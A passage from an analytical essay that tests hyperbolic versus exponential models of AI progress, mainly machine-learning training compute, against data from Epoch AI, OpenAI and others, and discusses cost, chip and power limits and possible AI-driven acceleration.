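AI 2027 can be behind on task length and ahead on research speed, because these are different quantities. The Anthropic finding is evidence of the feedback that a hyperbola needs, although Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version. But the data follow a line that became about twice as steep around October 2025, which is a piecewise exponential. If the growth were hyperbolic, the line would keep getting steeper, and one year is too short to see whether it does.

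### Five AI series and one pole

In February 2026, *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* half-jokingly fitted the same kind of curve to five measures of AI progress. The measures were scores on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam for language models), the amount of text a dollar buys from a model, the time between major releases, the share of code written by the assistant Copilot, and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. Each curve had the form k/(T − t) + c, where k and c are constants.

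The post tried many pole dates T for each series, looking for one that fitted better than the dates before and after it. Only the count of papers had such a date, a Tuesday in 2034. For the other four series, the fit kept improving as the pole moved further away, until the hyperbola was practically a straight line. The post concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while people's excitement about them is accelerating.

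The four negative results are weaker evidence than they appear. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so they could never follow a hyperbola to its pole. Copilot's share of code had only two data points, and a curve with two constants fits two points exactly whatever the pole date. The fit used the logarithm of the amount of text per dollar, so a straight line means exponential growth. Three of the MMLU scores were also wrong, but correcting them left the date unchanged to the millisecond because the date came entirely from the papers.

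The positive result can also occur without a real pole, because exponential growth curves upwards too, and this kind of hyperbola can match that curve only if its pole is at a finite date. For growth at a constant rate r, the hyperbola with the same slope and curvature in the middle of the data has its pole 2/r years later, or about 2.9 doubling times. An exponential that doubles every two years would therefore appear to have a pole about six years after the middle of the record, and adding newer data would keep shifting the pole to a later date.

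## Extending the curves to machine-learning compute

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train one AI model. It equals the number of chips, times the peak speed of each chip, times the share of that speed the chips reach in practice (their utilisation), times the length of the training run. A company chooses two of these factors, the number of chips and the length of the run. The records of raw speed that Nagy and colleagues fitted in 2011 also depended on such choices, though to a lesser extent, since a laboratory could buy a bigger machine.

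When quantities are multiplied together, their growth rates add. Epoch AI has estimated how fast each factor grew in the largest models since 2018. The last column is calculated from these rates.

| Factor | Growth per year | Doubling time on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 1.3 years |
| Length of the run | 1.53 times | 1.6 years |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 times | 2.0 years |
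| Utilisation (22 models only) | 1.1 times | about 7 years |

Multiplying the first three factors gives growth of about 3.6 times a year. Epoch AI measured 4.2 times a year directly, and attributes the difference to gaps in the data on each factor. Faster chips accounted for only about a quarter of the growth.

Training compute can therefore accelerate even when chip progress does not. Suppose chip speed per dollar doubles every two years. If budgets stay constant, training compute also doubles every two years. If companies then start tripling their budgets every year, the doubling time drops to about six months and stays there. This produces a piecewise exponential with one break, and the published series looks a lot like that.

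### The published series

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. The series ran from AlexNet, an image-recognition network trained on two graphics cards in under a week, to the Go-playing systems of 2017, which used 300,000 times as much compute. An addendum extended the data back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years before 2012. OpenAI chose well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate how much. OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term.

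Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, replied within weeks that experiments growing this fast would soon cost too much. The trend did stop almost immediately. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, while the trend implied about ten doublings. OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017.

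In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) studied 123 milestone systems and found that compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. They also identified a separate group of unusually large models, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, whose compute doubled about every ten months. For the years OpenAI had studied, their larger sample gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, so OpenAI seems to have measured that period well. Sevilla and colleagues think the rate was that high because OpenAI had mixed ordinary models with the first of the very large ones.

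In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the exercise with 333 models released since 2010. It now estimates that compute for the five largest language models at any given time has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold.

| Period | Models counted | Source | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | milestone systems | Sevilla and colleagues | 21.3 |
| 2012–2018 | selected large runs | OpenAI | 3.4 |
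| 2010–2022 | milestone systems, without the very large ones | Sevilla and colleagues | 5.7 |
| 2015–2022 | very large systems only | Sevilla and colleagues | 9.9 |
| 2010–2024 | ten largest at any time | Epoch AI | 5.0 |
| 2018–2024 | ten largest at any time, without two AlphaGo versions | Epoch AI | 5.8 |
| 2020–2026 | five largest language models at any time | Epoch AI | 5.2 |

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis also fitted a hyperbola and compared it with a plain exponential on a thousand samples redrawn from the data. The hyperbola had the better BIC score in 24% of samples when the data included all notable models, but in none when the data were limited to the ten largest models at any time. Exponentials with a break or a jump around 2018, followed by slower growth, did best for those largest models.

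The second result is weaker evidence against the hyperbola than it looks. The hyperbola scored 37 points worse than the exponential. A hyperbola from the 2011 family of curves could not do that much worse, because with a distant enough pole it is practically an exponential, and its extra constant would worsen its score by only about four to six points. Epoch AI must have either fitted a more rigid hyperbola or stopped its search before finding the best one. Still, a break towards slower growth counts against every hyperbola. Epoch AI also pointed out that its data begin in 2010 and that a longer view might suggest smooth acceleration.

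### Extending the 2018 rate

OpenAI estimated that AlexNet took 5 × 10^17 FLOP in September 2012. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, as in OpenAI's trend, it would have doubled about 45 times in the 154 months up to xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, reaching 2.2 × 10^31 FLOP. Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is still the largest published estimate. The projection is too high by a factor of 43,000.

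The table shows how the answer changes with the starting point and the rate.

| Starting point | Doubling time in months | FLOP in July 2025 | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, September 2012 | 3.4 | 2.2 × 10^31 | 43,000 times too high |
| 300,000 × AlexNet, December 2017 | 3.4 | 1.7 × 10^31 | 34,000 times too high |
| 300,000 × AlexNet, May 2018 | 3.4 | 6 × 10^30 | 12,000 times too high |
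| AlexNet | 3.5 | 9 × 10^30 | 18,000 times too high |
| AlexNet | 3.7 | 1.7 × 10^30 | 3,400 times too high |
| AlexNet | 6.2 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 33 times too low |

The starting point matters much less than the rate. OpenAI's post originally gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, as AI Impacts quotes it, and the later correction to 3.4 multiplies the 2025 value by about 2.4. The 6.2 months in the last row is the upper end of the 95% interval that Sevilla and colleagues calculated for AlexNet to AlphaZero. From AlexNet to Grok 4, compute doubled every 5.1 months on average, which is inside that interval. A careful forecaster in 2018 with the larger dataset would therefore have given a range that included the outcome, but the range would have covered so many powers of ten that few people would have found it useful.

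A hyperbola whose doubling time was 3.4 months in 2018 and shrinking would have missed by more than an exponential with a constant 3.4-month doubling time, though none of this tests a hyperbola directly.

### A straight line through two doubling times

In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time falls along a straight line. Sevilla and colleagues' rounded doubling times are 20 months for their first period and six months for their second. A line through these values at the periods' midpoints, 1981 and 2016, falls by 0.4 months a year, reaching 2.4 months in 2025 and zero in 2031.

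The measured doubling time of 5.2 months is more than twice the hyperbola's 2.4 months. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because 5.2 months is an average since 2020, and the hyperbola's doubling time averages about three months over the same period. But the difference compounds quickly. From the start of 2020 to the start of 2026, the hyperbola grows 13-million-fold, while Epoch AI estimates actual growth since 2020 at roughly 10,000-fold.

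Some of those years were in the data used to fit the line, so a fairer comparison starts in February 2022, where the data end. The trend in record-setting models then stood at about 10^24 FLOP. From there, the hyperbola gives 2.2 × 10^28 FLOP for July 2025, 44 times Grok 4's training compute. A plain exponential that doubles every six months gives 1.1 × 10^26, too low by a factor of 4.5. The exponential is closer unless the starting level was below about 3 × 10^23, roughly what GPT-3 had used two years earlier. This comparison uses only one model, three and a half years after the fit.

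A straight line can be drawn through any two points, so splitting the second period gives a better test. If growth had followed the line, the doubling time would have fallen from 7.2 months in 2013 to 4.8 months in 2019. Sevilla and colleagues found that it rose from 5.3 months in 2010–2016 to 6.7 months in 2016–2022. Nearly all the acceleration in their data came around 2010, when researchers took up deep learning.

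The pole also moves a long way if we count different models.

| Earlier doubling time (year) | Later doubling time (year) | Pole | Doubling time expected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months (1981) | 6 months (2016) | 2031 | 2.4 months |
| 21.3 months (1981), unrounded | 5.7 months (2016), unrounded | 2029 | 1.7 months |
| 19.9 months (1980), record-setting models | 7.2 months (2012), record-setting models | 2031 | 2.2 months |
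| 21.3 months (1981) | 9.9 months (2019), very large models | 2052 | 8.1 months |
| 24 months (1985), OpenAI | 3.4 months (2015), OpenAI | 2020 | none, the pole has passed |

With OpenAI's figures, someone drawing this line in 2018 would have put the pole about two years away. With the very large models, the pole is in 2052 and the result reverses, because compute has since grown faster than the line requires. Using those models is also reasonable, since they were at the frontier and the 5.2-month doubling time also describes frontier models. The reversal is probably due to noise, as there were only 16 of them and the interval around their 9.9-month doubling time ran from 7.7 to 17 months. The test counts against the 2031 pole but provides very little evidence about hyperbolas with later poles.

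Even the recent figures depend on which models are included. Including the two AlphaGo versions lowers Epoch AI's estimate of growth after 2018 from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year. Using only OpenAI's flagship GPT models, which provide five data points, raises it to 10.9 times a year.

### Money, chips and electricity

Most of the growth in training compute now comes from spending. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49. Multiplied together, these give 5.2, almost exactly the growth in compute. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Spending may have grown faster since then, although the two estimates may not cover comparable models.

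In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) studied the machines used for training runs. They found that the leading AI supercomputers doubled in speed every nine months between 2019 and early 2025, while their cost and power use doubled about every year. If those trends continued, the leading machine in June 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, as much power as nine nuclear reactors produce. Pilz and colleagues thought companies could probably find the chips and the money, but that power would be the main constraint, because no existing industrial site draws nearly that much. Companies might avoid this constraint by spreading one training run over several sites.

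That 2030 machine would need 34 years at full speed to perform the 2.2 × 10^31 FLOP that OpenAI's trend gives for 2025.

So far, construction has outpaced the projection. The leading machine in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 Nvidia H100-class chips. At the growth rate Pilz and colleagues measured, the leader in November 2026 would equal about 900,000 H100s. Epoch AI puts the actual leader, Colossus 2, at 1.5 million, and finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million in January 2028, which would slow the doubling time to eleven months if no other site gets there first.

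Chip supply is growing more slowly than training compute. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about six times in 2023. If the compute used in a training run grows five times a year, the run needs a rising share of those chips or more time. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, but runs can't keep lengthening for long. If their length grows 1.53 times a year, a run of 100 days becomes one of 840 days within five years, and the developer would do better to wait and start later on faster chips. Epoch AI expects that growth could slow after 2027 because runs stop getting longer. If they do stop, the other two factors in the first table give a doubling time of nearly ten months.

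Companies can also take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, they will have about 80% of the total in five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production.

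For compute to keep growing fourfold a year, capital spending would have to rise about 2.7 times a year, even if chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, which is almost 1% of world output, spending would reach $19 trillion in 2030. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest cloud companies were already on course in June 2026 to spend more on capital than their operations brought in. A hyperbola requires the growth rate itself to keep rising, so the money would run out even sooner.

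### What the series leaves out

Until 2025, each new GPT model used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue that pattern. But GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in training method. Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text (pre-training), then refine it on chosen examples and tasks (post-training). Pre-training used to take about a hundred times as much compute as post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at tasks, to get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the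 pre-training compute. OpenAI could then get a better model from a smaller run, and it did not yet have the data or the time to apply the new method at GPT-4.5's scale.

Epoch AI expected training compute to resume its earlier growth once post-training became a large part of the total. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months, a rate that could not last much more than a year. GPT-6 Astra has come out since, but there is no published figure for its compute, so nobody outside OpenAI can check the forecast.

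The shift also makes the quantity harder to define. If a large model writes the practice material for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the large model's training counts towards the smaller one's total. The series covers only final training runs, whereas Epoch AI reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Much of the growth in computing is also in running finished models. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for total computing capacity.

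Measuring a company's total compute avoids some of these problems. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, doubling about every six months. Two years of data from one company can't show whether the growth rate is rising.

The biggest gap in the data now comes from developers not disclosing training compute. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited data on closed models released after early 2025, so its growth rate "since 2020" mostly describes the period before then. Many of its figures are guesses. It marks its estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, as speculative and gives a range whose upper end is about four times its lower end. The closed frontier models of 2026 have no published estimates even that reliable.

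However, even hidden models could not have kept up with the hyperbola that has its pole in 2031. Starting from Grok 4, that curve reaches about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by November 2026. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak. At one-third utilisation, the figure OpenAI usually assumed, Colossus 2 would need nearly 13 years for such a run. All the AI chips sold in the world by the end of 2025 would together complete less than a third of it in a hundred days. Growth of five times a year from Grok 4 gives about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. A model of that size may exist, but training it would have taken the whole of Colossus 2, the largest site on record, about a hundred days.

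### If AI speeds up its own development

Growth could accelerate again, because the limits above assume that people do the research and that AI has little effect on the economy. If AI systems make chip designers and engineers more productive, performance per dollar could improve faster. If AI systems generate enough revenue, budgets could keep growing. The same feedback produces a pole in Sandberg's growth models.

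There is some evidence for both halves of the loop. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents had recently been doubling about every month, and METR, in its review of Anthropic, attributed most of a recent speed-up in the company's research to AI. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. Epoch AI says that compute growth can continue at its recent pace only if AI starts to accelerate the economy dramatically, so people who expect that can accept every limit in the previous sections and still forecast acceleration.

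Faster research would not necessarily speed up the growth of training compute. Researchers might use AI to find better algorithms, and the reasoning methods of 2024 led to a smaller GPT-5. Capabilities could then improve faster while compute stayed on its exponential trend or fell below it. A constant doubling time would therefore count against a hyperbola in compute but would not refute the feedback argument.

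If the feedback worked through money and chips, doubling times would have to keep falling. The hyperbola with its pole in 2031 requires doubling times of 1.6 months in 2027 and 1.2 months in 2028. With a later pole, they might fall from five months to four and then to three. A single drop to a new, constant doubling time would be another break in the trend, like the one around 2010.

A sustained acceleration would take years to detect in finished models. Epoch AI estimates that compute for notable models grew 4.4 times a year over the 27 months from February 2022 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 11.8. That interval corresponds to doubling times of 3.4 to 20 months, a range that includes both OpenAI's trend and the pace before 2010. Chip sales and construction should show an acceleration earlier, since a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. New capacity now doubles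 every nine months. Epoch AI sees signs that this growth is slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect buyers waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips.
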